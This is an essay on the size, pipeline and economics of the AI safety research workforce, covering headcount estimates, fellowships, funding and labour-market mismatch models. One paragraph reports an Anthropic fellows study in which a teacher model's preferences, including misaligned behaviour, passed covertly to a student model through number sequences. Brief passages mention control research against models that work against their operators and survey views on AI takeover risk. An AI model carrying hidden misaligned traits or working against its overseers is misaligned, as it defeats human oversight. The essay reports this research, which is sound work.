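# Expanding the talent pool or better allocating existing people in AI safety research

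## How people enter AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. On the technical side, alignment researchers try to get models to pursue what their developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its operators. The non-technical side, often called AI governance, includes policy, law, forecasting and advocacy.

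Most employers in AI safety research are frontier laboratories, non-profits, universities or government institutes. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have their own safety teams; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The non-profits include METR and Redwood Research. University research groups form around individual professors, and the government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute.

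Many of these employers say they are short of researchers but turn away most applicants. "Short of researchers" can mean at least three things.

The first is a lack of supply, meaning too few people who are able and willing to do AI safety research at a given level of pay and conditions. For example, an engineer at a software company who would move to a safety non-profit for $250,000 a year but not for $150,000 is part of the supply only at the higher salary, even though her abilities are the same.

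Allocation refers to which people fill which roles, at which employers and on which research problems. If an interpretability researcher at Anthropic moved to the AI Security Institute to run evaluations, that would change the field's allocation without changing the number of researchers.

Retention is the share of people in the field who stay in it from one year to the next. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026. Such a departure lowers retention if the person leaves safety work altogether, but changes only allocation if they move to another safety employer.

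### How many people there are

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one detailed public count of the field, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-timers. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical side appears to have doubled in three years and the non-technical side to have grown fivefold.

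He listed every safety organisation he could find, with its founding year, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's size after looking at its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, and the non-technical list has 49 with 500 FTEs. The largest technical staffs on the list are at the AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30), while OpenAI has 15.

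Those laboratory figures surprised some readers, one of whom put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, so he might have missed many staff who sometimes work on safety. His count also leaves out anyone doing relevant research at an organisation he did not find or did not consider a safety organisation. The count could also be too high. Readers of his earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), had pointed out that some researchers hold positions at several institutes, so a count by institute can include the same person twice.

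The growth rates should be treated with more caution than the totals. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and got growth of 21 per cent a year in FTEs. But he assumed that each organisation had been its present size since its founding. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began, which he accepts is probably too high. Under this assumption, his curve rises only when someone founds a new organisation, not when an existing one grows, so the 21 per cent probably understates how fast the number of posts has grown.

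Comparing 300 in 2022 directly with 600 in 2025 gives growth of about 26 per cent a year, but this may overstate growth because the 2025 list includes organisations missing from the earlier one. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised past years' figures only upwards, and suggested that, if the pattern held, the true 2025 total could be 50 to 100 per cent above the published one. McAleese answered that the longer list and the change of model could account for the revisions.

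He reports that the non-technical side grew by roughly 30 per cent a year. He also says that a straight line fits those data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage can only be a loose description.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Weronika Zurek, a fieldbuilder (someone who works on recruiting and training people for the field), searched for a reliable one in late April but could not find it. Her review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), covers about three years of writing on hiring by people in the field. The most recent headcount estimate that she rated as high quality dated from 2023.

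Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, made a rough count of safety staff at the largest AI companies by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson turned to the firm after all four companies declined to give her their numbers, and she published the results in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026).

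McAleese's two lists together give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic 105 FTEs. A few months of hiring may explain some of the gap between this and Glass.ai's count, but much of it must come from definitions. Glass.ai included security staff, people who try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, three of the companies said its figure was too low, though they didn't offer another. The number of safety researchers at the employers that matter most is uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it depends on what counts as safety research.

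### From a first course to a job

Researchers usually enter AI safety through fellowships, which are programmes lasting weeks or months in which newcomers do research under a mentor, often before their first job in the field. A progression of courses and bootcamps has developed around these fellowships.

Some people start with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches the basics of AI safety, and go on to a career in the field. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference and so a weak source, 37 per cent of BlueDot's 2022 cohort work full-time in AI safety. This figure doesn't measure how many of them would have got there without the course.

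Next she goes to ARENA to gain practical skill. It is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that runs two or three times a year. After that she starts applying for fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts the programmes by how ready an applicant should be. Its most competitive technical stage includes MATS, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. The programmes seldom require a doctorate. Timing is often the bigger obstacle, since most programmes accept applications only briefly, once or twice a year (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*).

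Applying to AI safety fellowships can take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an application to MATS: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The application also required two references and did not lead to an offer.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) places its fellows with mentors from AI laboratories, the AI Security Institute and non-profits. In summer 2026 the programme ran for twelve weeks, and MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, housing, a research manager and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters of fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months, so someone who finishes the summer programme in August may not be looking for a job until the following year.

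The laboratories now run their own fellowship programmes. In one project at Anthropic, fellows used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student developed the same preference, though the numbers contained no reference to owls. This happened only when both had the same base model. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

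A fellowship at an AI company can work as a long job interview. According to the announcement of the *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, more than 40 per cent of the first cohort later joined Anthropic full-time. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026, due to run until February 2027.

Fellowships are also a route into AI governance. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks getting to know the field before they settle on a proposal with a supervisor. Zurek found about 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guesses that together they have graduates in the mid-hundreds each year.

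Careers are less orderly than the ladder suggests. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Jazon Szabo, who has a doctorate in alignment from King's College London and had already completed two technical safety fellowships, LASR and MATS, before starting a third at ERA. He also teaches BlueDot courses. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists Christopher Leong, who had been through ARENA and other programmes and had helped run a fellowship in Sydney. People like these may appear on the alumni lists of three or four programmes.

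### Thousands of fellows, hundreds of posts

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programmes in 2026, but she does not explain in her review how she arrived at that range. By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years, so most of the 2026 graduates must come from other programmes.

At McAleese's growth rate of 21 per cent, the 600 technical FTEs would increase by only roughly 125 a year, or one additional post for every sixteen to twenty fellows. The non-technical side would add another 150, but technical fellowships mostly don't train people for those posts.

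This ratio does not give the odds of getting a job, because the 125 is net growth, what remains after hires have replaced the people who left. If, for illustration, a tenth of the 600 left each year, employers would need 60 recruits to replace them, so there would be 185 openings, or eleven to fourteen fellows for each. If McAleese's total is also half of the true one, as his reader thought possible, the ratio halves. The 2,000 completed fellowships also represent fewer than 2,000 people if some do two in a year, and not all of those people want a job straight away. Some are in the middle of a degree, some go into an extension, and some start an organisation and so create new posts. The two figures also belong to different years, since McAleese fitted his curve to data that end in 2025.

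MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. This figure measures where former fellows are at one moment, not how many stay from one year to the next, so it is not a retention rate in the sense defined above. If the same share of 2,000 graduates found safety work in 2026, 1,600 people would enter the field within a year or so, more than two and a half times McAleese's estimate of the entire technical field. These figures don't fit together, perhaps because the field is much larger than he thought, the 2,000 includes many people twice, or most programmes place far fewer of their fellows than MATS does. All three could be true, though Zurek leans towards the last explanation, at least for short and remote programmes. She also warns that MATS's prestige may make its fellows unusually easy to place.

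However, no plausible correction turns 125 posts into 2,000, which makes the employers' complaint puzzling. The demand for staff looks real. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's chief executive said in autumn 2026 that vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91 per cent in twelve months, though LinkedIn's category is broad enough to include policy and child-safety roles. METR is a clearer case. It had around 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers; McAleese had counted 31 the year before. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* repeats her explanation that METR lacked talent, not money, and the posts it was advertising paid up to $503,000 a year.

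The same thing happens one step earlier, when people apply to fellowships. Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and that many also tend to take fewer fellows than they have room for.

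## What it means to be short of researchers

A shortage of researchers can mean at least four things. Employers may have posts they cannot fill at the pay they offer. Pay may be rising because supply lags behind demand. One more good hire may be very valuable to an organisation. Or there may be too few researchers for the size of the problem, whether or not anyone has advertised jobs for them. A field can be short of researchers in one sense but not another, so METR can struggle to hire even while fellowship graduates far outnumber new posts.

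### Unfilled posts and rising pay

*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) uses the narrowest meaning of a labour shortage, which is unfilled vacancies. Firms want to hire more workers than they can find at the wage they are paying. In the textbook account, this does not last, because employers who cannot fill a post offer higher pay, which attracts workers and deters some employers from hiring until the vacancies disappear.

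If a post stays open for a year, one should ask why the employer doesn't pay more. Vipul Naik raised this question about organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, he suggested that they might simply be paying too little, although there are considerations on the other side. Low pay is a less obvious explanation for METR, whose posts pay up to $503,000, but even that may be less than some candidates could earn at a frontier laboratory.

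Vacancies can also persist even when employers raise pay. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether, and in what sense, the United States had a shortage of scientists and engineers after the war. They answered that pay was rising towards the level at which supply would equal demand, but growing demand kept raising that level. Arrow and Capron (1959) developed this explanation in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*.

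For a single occupation the model needs only two relations. Let X be the number of unfilled posts and p the level of pay. Employers raise pay in proportion to the shortage, so pay grows by kX a year, where k measures how quickly they react. Demand at any given level of pay grows by g posts a year, and each extra dollar of pay closes m posts of the gap, partly by attracting workers and partly by discouraging employers. The shortage therefore changes by g − mkX a year. It starts at zero, grows, and levels off at

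X = g/(mk),

while pay goes on rising by g/m a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that demand for researchers grows by 100 posts a year and that each $10,000 of extra pay closes the gap by 100 posts. Pay must then rise by $10,000 a year to keep up with demand. If employers raise pay by $100 a year for every unfilled post, the shortage settles at 100 posts. If they raise it by $200, the shortage settles at 50. In both cases pay ends up rising by $10,000 a year, and the shortage lasts as long as demand keeps growing.

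Arrow's full model has many occupations whose workers can partly replace one another. When demand grows for some occupations, pay rises in the others too, because employers turn to substitutes and workers move to where pay is better. Safety organisations could face rising salaries for this reason alone, since they recruit from the same pool of machine-learning engineers as the rest of the AI industry.

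### Shortages without vacancies

The claim that there are too few researchers for the size of the problem is a different kind of claim, because it is about how much society should spend. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001), Paul Romer cites a calculation by Chad Jones and John Williams that optimal spending on research and development could be four times actual spending. If they were right, America was short of many scientists even though no firm had vacancies for them. Someone who thinks that 600 technical researchers are too few to make AI safe is making the same kind of claim, which higher pay would not settle and a survey of vacancies could not refute.

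*Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference between these constraints with two imaginary organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which barely covers its present costs, and has turned away several good people who wrote to it unprompted. Only A has unfilled posts, because B has no money to create any, though B's work may be just as important.

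The binding constraint is the input that would raise research output most if it alone increased. For A that is suitable people, and for B it is money. If every organisation in the field were like B, training more researchers would only produce more rejected applicants. An organisation with money and good applicants may instead be constrained by having nobody free to assess them, or nobody to supervise them once they are hired.

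### The talent-gap debate, 2015 to 2019

Much of the AI safety field's vocabulary for describing a shortage of researchers comes from effective altruism, particularly from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Many effective altruists were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs to donate much of their salary. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours urged them to think more about jobs that organisations could not fill. The movement already had access to a lot of money from members earning to give and from outside philanthropists, so another donor would add less than another capable employee.

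In August 2016, 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations, ten of which were looking for generalist researchers, according to its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017). In 2017 and 2018, it asked leaders in the effective altruism movement how much in extra donations they would give up to keep their most recent hire. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (80,000 Hours, 2018) reports that the median answer was several hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee and millions for a senior one.

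These sums are enormous for small charities, but they are little direct evidence about AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports that most respondents answered at a leaders' meeting in Oakland. The sample left out several organisations that did direct work, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, one of the main academic groups in AI safety at the time. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* (2018) argued that different causes had different gaps. A commenter on it complained that the whole debate was about organisations with an effective altruist label, when most of the good people could do lay outside them.

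80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) also reports that about half of the leaders would have given up two suitable hires in two years' time in exchange for their last hire. If they meant it, they were discounting the value of a researcher at a rate of at least 41 per cent a year, since 1.41 squared is about 2. To such an employer, a researcher who will finish a training programme in two years is worth at most half as much as one who can start today.

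Readers noticed that these organisations were not behaving as if staff were so valuable. They were hiring slowly, somewhere between 30 and 50 people in the previous year across all of them. Part of the explanation lies in what the question measures. A leader who answers it is comparing a hire with a sum of donations, so the answer is a ratio:

answer = value of the hire ÷ value of one more dollar.

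The ratio can be large because the hire is very good or because the organisation has little use for another dollar. Suppose two organisations each have an employee whose work is worth $200,000 (the numbers here are invented). The first could put an extra dollar to full use, so its leader would give up $200,000 to keep the employee. The second has a full bank account and would get only ten cents' worth of good from an extra dollar, so its leader would give up $2 million, ten times as much for an equally valuable employee. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this problem. It would disappear if leaders remembered that they could pass surplus donations to others, but 80,000 Hours expected that they often forgot.

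Another difficulty is that the question concerns someone the organisation has already hired. She may be the best of several hundred applicants, she knows the job, and keeping her spares her employer another round of hiring. Her value is therefore a poor guide to the value of the next person on the list. An organisation could honestly value its latest hire at $1 million and its best rejected applicant at nothing, and the rejected applicant's value is what matters for deciding whether more people should train for the work.

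80,000 Hours offered another explanation, which went beyond the survey, that some applicants may be able to do the job well but unable to show this to the organisations hiring. In early 2019 applicants took up this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one described spending a year applying to the movement's organisations without getting a job. Soon afterwards Toon Alfrink argued there that the movement was constrained by vetting, because it had money and willing people but too few staff with the time and judgement to tell which people and projects deserved support. On this view, more donations or trained applicants would not help much until the movement could assess more people and projects.

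By then 80,000 Hours had largely given up the phrase it had made popular. The first correction in its November 2018 article, *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, is that fields lack specific skills and are rarely short of "talent" in general. In April 2019 it added a warning to the 2015 article that readers could be misled if they read it alone. Leaders still answered in the old terms. In a 2019 survey they rated how far talent held them back at 3 out of 5, and funding at 1 out of 5, according to a critic's summary, *Is EA bottlenecked*. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was still asking leaders how valuable different kinds of hire were, with 25 respondents at the movement's coordination forum and seven more from other organisations.

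When an AI safety employer says that "talent is the constraint", it may mean that it needs three people with ten years' experience, but a reader without that experience may conclude that she should apply.

### What money buys

If a field really is short of people, an obvious remedy is to raise pay. How well that works depends on how many more people the higher pay attracts.

Suppose that a field spends its whole budget B on salaries and pays each of its L researchers the same wage w. Then

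B = wL.

The elasticity of labour supply, e, is the percentage rise in the number of workers for each one per cent rise in pay. If it is the same at every level of pay, and we choose units to make the constant equal to one, supply is

L = w^e.

The second equation gives w = L^(1/e). Substituting this into the first gives B = L^(1 + 1/e), and therefore

L = B^(e/(1+e)) and w = B^(1/(1+e)).

Doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1+e)), and the rest of the money goes into pay:

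| Elasticity of supply | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

Even if the elasticity of labor supply were 2, which would be high for a skilled occupation, doubling spending would fund far fewer than twice as many researchers.

If everyone in the field gets the same wage, attracting one more researcher means raising pay slightly for everyone who already works there. By the same algebra, the total cost of hiring her is w(1 + 1/e), which is one and a half times her salary at an elasticity of 2 and three times at 0.5. Part of the large sums in the surveys could therefore be rational, but the millions for senior staff are harder to explain this way.

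All this applies to the field as a whole. A single employer faces a much more elastic supply because it can hire from its competitors. If METR raised its salaries by 10%, it might attract several people from the AI Security Institute or a frontier laboratory's safety team. METR would have solved its problem only by moving existing researchers within the field.

### Evidence from American science

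Romer based his argument on the extreme version of this model, in which the supply of scientists does not respond to pay at all. A government subsidy for research then only raises wages. Every firm that receives a subsidy believes it can hire more scientists, and any one of them may be right, but they cannot all hire more because the total number of scientists is fixed.

Romer's main evidence on wages comes from Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*. Goolsbee used a large government household survey to compare the pay of American scientific workers with federal research spending over time. During the defence build-up under Reagan, between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of national income. Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, imply that this raised the pay of physicists by 6.2 per cent and of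 aeronautical engineers by 5 per cent. According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise, which makes a general increase in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what federal research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher wages as additional research. He also pointed out that firms without federal contracts, such as some computer makers, had to match the higher salaries and so could afford fewer engineers.

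More recent data show an even weaker response. *Defensive Hiring* links American inventors between 1970 and 2019 to the stock-market value of their patents. When that value rose by 1 per cent in a research field, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14 per cent. The increase was 0.17 per cent up to 1995 and 0.07 per cent afterwards. At the later rate, doubling the budget would add 5 per cent more people.

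The situation in AI safety is probably not as bad as this. The patent figures measure the response to an invention's value, and few inventors receive all of that value as pay. The safety field is also tiny next to the industry it can recruit from, and some of its workers care more about the cause than the salary. A few hundred engineers moving from the AI industry to safety would not noticeably affect the industry but would transform the safety field. How readily they can move depends on how hard it is to change research field. There seems to be no published estimate of the elasticity for AI safety itself, so choosing between the rows of the table is largely guesswork.

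Elasticity also depends on whether students know what they could earn. Romer had an assistant begin applications to the top ten American graduate departments in each of six scientific and engineering subjects. None of the 60 departments sent information on what their graduates earned, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools included it in their first packet.

When American universities did create more doctoral places in science and engineering, foreigners took most of them. The universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in these fields in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. The number earned by American citizens rose from 8,000 to about 10,000, while the number earned by foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. The elasticity of supply can therefore be much lower among a country's own citizens than worldwide, and the lower elasticity applies to an employer that cannot sponsor visas.

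Romer wanted to subsidise the supply of scientists. He proposed grants to universities that trained more of them, exams to measure what students had learned, and a new kind of graduate fellowship. The formula shows why this might be better value. If training doubles the number of people willing to work at each level of pay, and the budget stays the same, the figures in the table swap places. The field gets 59 per cent more researchers at an elasticity of 0.5, and 26 per cent more at an elasticity of 2. Training therefore adds more researchers when the elasticity is low, which is when a larger budget adds fewer.

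But this happens only if pay falls, by 37 per cent in the first case, and if the new people are as good as the old ones. If employers keep salaries where they are, the same budget pays for the same number of people, and the extra trainees only add to the number of rejected applicants. AI safety fellowships are a supply subsidy of the kind Romer discusses, and neither condition obviously holds for them. METR's salaries have not fallen as the number of fellowship graduates has grown, which suggests that METR does not regard most of them as substitutes for the people it wants.

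### When a budget doubles quickly

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of biomedical research, and the doubling of its budget shows what can happen when money reaches a research field faster than the field can adjust. The budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66 per cent after inflation in research costs (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009, *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*). Congress then held the budget almost flat, and by 2007 inflation had cut its real value by 10.9 per cent.

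Much of the money went into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new grants the NIH awarded each year rose by 30 per cent, while their average value rose by 59 per cent before adjusting for inflation. This is close to the split in the table for an elasticity of 0.5, but partly by coincidence, because the NIH sets the size of its grants and they pay for equipment as well as people.

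The number of junior researchers grew quickly too. Senior scientists used their grants to hire postdocs, who have doctorates but no permanent post, many of them from abroad. The number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but in the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 per cent could expect research posts in universities. This decline began in the 1980s, so the doubling did not cause it, but the extra money did not reverse it.

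Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crisis that followed with a model that economists normally apply to factories. The number of researchers this year is last year's number, less those who leave, plus those who enter:

K_t = (1 − δ)K_(t−1) + I_t,

where K is the number of researchers, δ the share who leave each year, and I the number of newcomers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 researchers and loses a tenth of them a year. It needs 100 newcomers to stand still. If it grows to 2,000 over five years by adding 200 a year, it needs 300 newcomers in the first year and 380 in the fifth. In the sixth year it has reached its target and needs only 200. Nobody has cut the budget, but openings have almost halved, just as the largest group of trainees comes looking for them.

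Biomedicine fared worse because real spending fell. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate for new proposals dropped from 24 per cent to 16 per cent, as submissions rose from 18,738 to 22,150 and awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612. Scientists who were unsure of keeping their laboratories applied repeatedly, which also left them less time to review one another's proposals. Repeat applications may also be inflating the application numbers at AI safety fellowships. If acceptance rates fall and each candidate applies to five programmes instead of two, the number of applications more than doubles with no new candidates.

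The doubling's effect on science is harder to judge. Biomedical publications from American laboratories rose steadily, with no jump. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that a grant made only a small difference to how much they published, though a larger one for younger scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that they have no record of what would have happened without the extra money. They conclude that the same sum would probably have achieved more if Congress had spread it over more years, because setting up five laboratories at once disrupts research more than five times as much as setting up one.

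### Money and priorities in 2026

There is no reliable total for philanthropic funding of AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Zurek thinks well over half comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). She expects much more money if Anthropic goes public. When she wrote her review in the spring, a prediction market put the chance of that happening before the end of March 2027 at 84 per cent.

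Philanthropists pay only part of the field's salaries, since the frontier laboratories and governments pay their own staff. If, for illustration, donors covered half of the total and doubled what they give, the field's budget would rise by 50 per cent. The number of researchers would then rise by 14 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 31 per cent at an elasticity of 2. On McAleese's count of 600 technical researchers, that is about 85 to 185 more people. Some non-profits could grow much faster by hiring from the laboratories, but this would not add researchers to the field.

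Before any of this happens, grantmakers have to give out the money, and there are few of them. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whom Zurek cites, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and they regularly pass over promising projects for lack of time. Even at $200 million a year and 60 grantmakers, each would be responsible for more than $3 million a year, and more money makes the shortage worse. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from four grantmakers to ten. Zurek suspects, though no funder has told her so, that they could not grow much faster without hiring worse people. This is very close to Alfrink's 2019 complaint.

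A large gift from new Anthropic millionaires, spent within a few years, would look much like the NIH doubling, which suggests spending it slowly. But Freeman and Van Reenen were thinking of a research system that America would want for generations, and many people in AI safety do not think they have that long. In February 2026 the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on AI and other threats to humanity's survival, surveyed people due to attend. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than nine-tenths of the jobs in the 2025 economy. For someone who believes this, more research now may be worth some waste and a few ruined careers in the 2030s.

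In their memos for the meeting, leaders broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. No survey question tested this, but respondents were asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

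Respondents also leaned very slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the risk of a misaligned AI taking over, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Those who expected such AI by 2032 wanted more resources for this risk, and those who expected it later wanted fewer. The risk of people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it.

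These answers come only from the 59 attendees who agreed to publication, and one person who commented on the results thought the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also pointed out that the question about dangers was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed one and had to vote against something.

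Still, leaders who call talent the constraint but rank technical research tenth are unlikely to want more of the technical researchers that the fellowships mostly produce. One respondent wrote that recruiting experienced people who could found and lead organisations mattered much more than bringing in more juniors, and that most existing fellowships worked as internship programmes for the laboratories.

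## Why vacancies and rejected applicants coexist

Every labour market has vacancies and job seekers at the same time, because hiring takes time. Employers have to advertise, read applications and interview people, and applicants have to find suitable posts and wait for answers. Economists summarise this in a matching function, a formula giving the number of hires from the number of job seekers and the number of vacancies. A common version is

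M = A·U^0.5·V^0.5,

where M is the number of hires in a year, U the number of seekers and V the number of vacancies. A is match efficiency, or how many hires result from given numbers of seekers and vacancies. Slow recruitment lowers it, and so do unclear advertisements and applicants who aim at the wrong jobs.

In an invented field with 1,000 seekers, 100 vacancies and a match efficiency of 0.2, employers would make about 63 hires a year, so 37 posts would stay empty and 937 seekers would not find work. If training programmes doubled the number of seekers, hires would rise to about 89. Employers could get the same increase with no new seekers by raising match efficiency by 41 per cent.

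Doubling the number of job seekers helps employers but lowers each seeker's chance of a job from 6.3 to 4.5 per cent. Before the doubling, one more vacancy adds about 0.32 of a hire and one more seeker only 0.03, a tenfold difference that arises because there are ten seekers for each vacancy. If the formula describes AI safety, where fellowship graduates far outnumber new posts, another graduate adds very little to hiring.

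The matching formula may not describe AI safety hiring well. With 100 posts, it gives 100 hires at 2,500 applicants and more hires than posts beyond that. It also assumes that match efficiency stays the same however many people apply. If an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 applicants slows screening enough to cut match efficiency by 29 per cent, hires stay at 63 despite the extra training.

### Junior applicants and senior posts

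Match efficiency can be low because seekers and vacancies are of different kinds. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, measured how much this mattered in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis. In its simplest form, their mismatch index is

1 − Σ (v_i/v)^0.5·(u_i/u)^0.5,

where v_i/v is the share of all vacancies that are in sector i and u_i/u is the share of all seekers who are looking there. The index gives the fraction of hires lost, compared with what a planner could achieve by moving seekers freely between sectors. It is zero when every sector has the same share of seekers as of vacancies, and one when all the seekers are in sectors with no vacancies.

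American unemployment rose from 4.6 per cent in 2006 to 10 per cent in October 2009. Şahin and colleagues estimated that mismatch between occupations explained at most 1.6 percentage points of that rise, or just under a third. Mismatch between industries explained 0.75 percentage points, and mismatch between places explained almost nothing.

Now imagine an AI safety field in which juniors are 90 per cent of the seekers but only 20 per cent of the vacancies are for them (these shares are invented too). Seniors are the other 10 per cent of seekers, with 80 per cent of the vacancies. The index is

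1 − (0.2 × 0.9)^0.5 − (0.8 × 0.1)^0.5 = 1 − 0.424 − 0.283 = 0.293,

so the field loses about 29 per cent of its hires. With 1,000 seekers, 100 vacancies and the same match efficiency as before, hires fall from 63 to 45. Even this is too generous, because the formula puts 27 juniors into 20 junior posts. If junior hires stop at 20, the total is 38.

To avoid the loss, the planner would send 800 of the 1,000 seekers to compete for senior posts. But the field has only 100 seniors, so the other 700 would be juniors, and an employer who needs someone to run a research team can't use a recent graduate, however good the matching is. In this case, the index counts a shortage of seniors as misallocation.

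Şahin and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because their planner moves people at no cost, while real workers would have to retrain or move house. But the index can miss mismatch within a category. If a county has many vacancies for web developers and many unemployed web developers, the index is low, even if none of those developers knows the technology employers now use.

It matters which reading is right. In the invented field, another 100 juniors would add no hires, because the junior posts are already full. Another 100 seniors would raise senior hires from 18 to 25. Rewriting 20 of the senior posts for juniors would do more, adding about 15 hires, but only if juniors could do useful work in those posts and somebody had time to supervise them.

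Economists also differ on what a vacancy indicates. Şahin and colleagues treat it as a sign that a firm is trying to hire, while Robert Shimer, in a rival model, treats it as a sign that the firm has tried and failed. American vacancies last only two to four weeks on average, which fits the first view better, but some AI safety posts stay open for months.

### What the open posts ask for

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) is the best count of seniority in advertised posts, but it covers only 69 roles, which were all those listed in the public recruitment feeds of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent were accessible to someone early in their career, meaning that the title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the description asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title,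 such as director or chief of staff. Eleven of the 69 roles specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

That leaves almost half the roles with no clear sign of seniority. If all of them were closed to juniors, the junior share of vacancies would be 6 per cent, and if all were open it would be 54 per cent. Under the same invented assumption that juniors are 90 per cent of seekers, the mismatch index would be between 9 and 46 per cent. The count also covers every kind of job, so it is weak evidence about researchers in particular. AIS Hiring Snapshot found a similar early-career share on Anthropic's job board, though most of those jobs have nothing to do with safety.

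Employers in the wider AI industry have the same complaint. In Britain, Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025) found that 35 per cent of organisations struggled to fill AI roles, and that senior posts were especially hard to fill. Employers' main complaints were that candidates lacked work experience (31 per cent) or technical skills (30 per cent). Safety organisations are therefore competing with other AI employers for experienced people.

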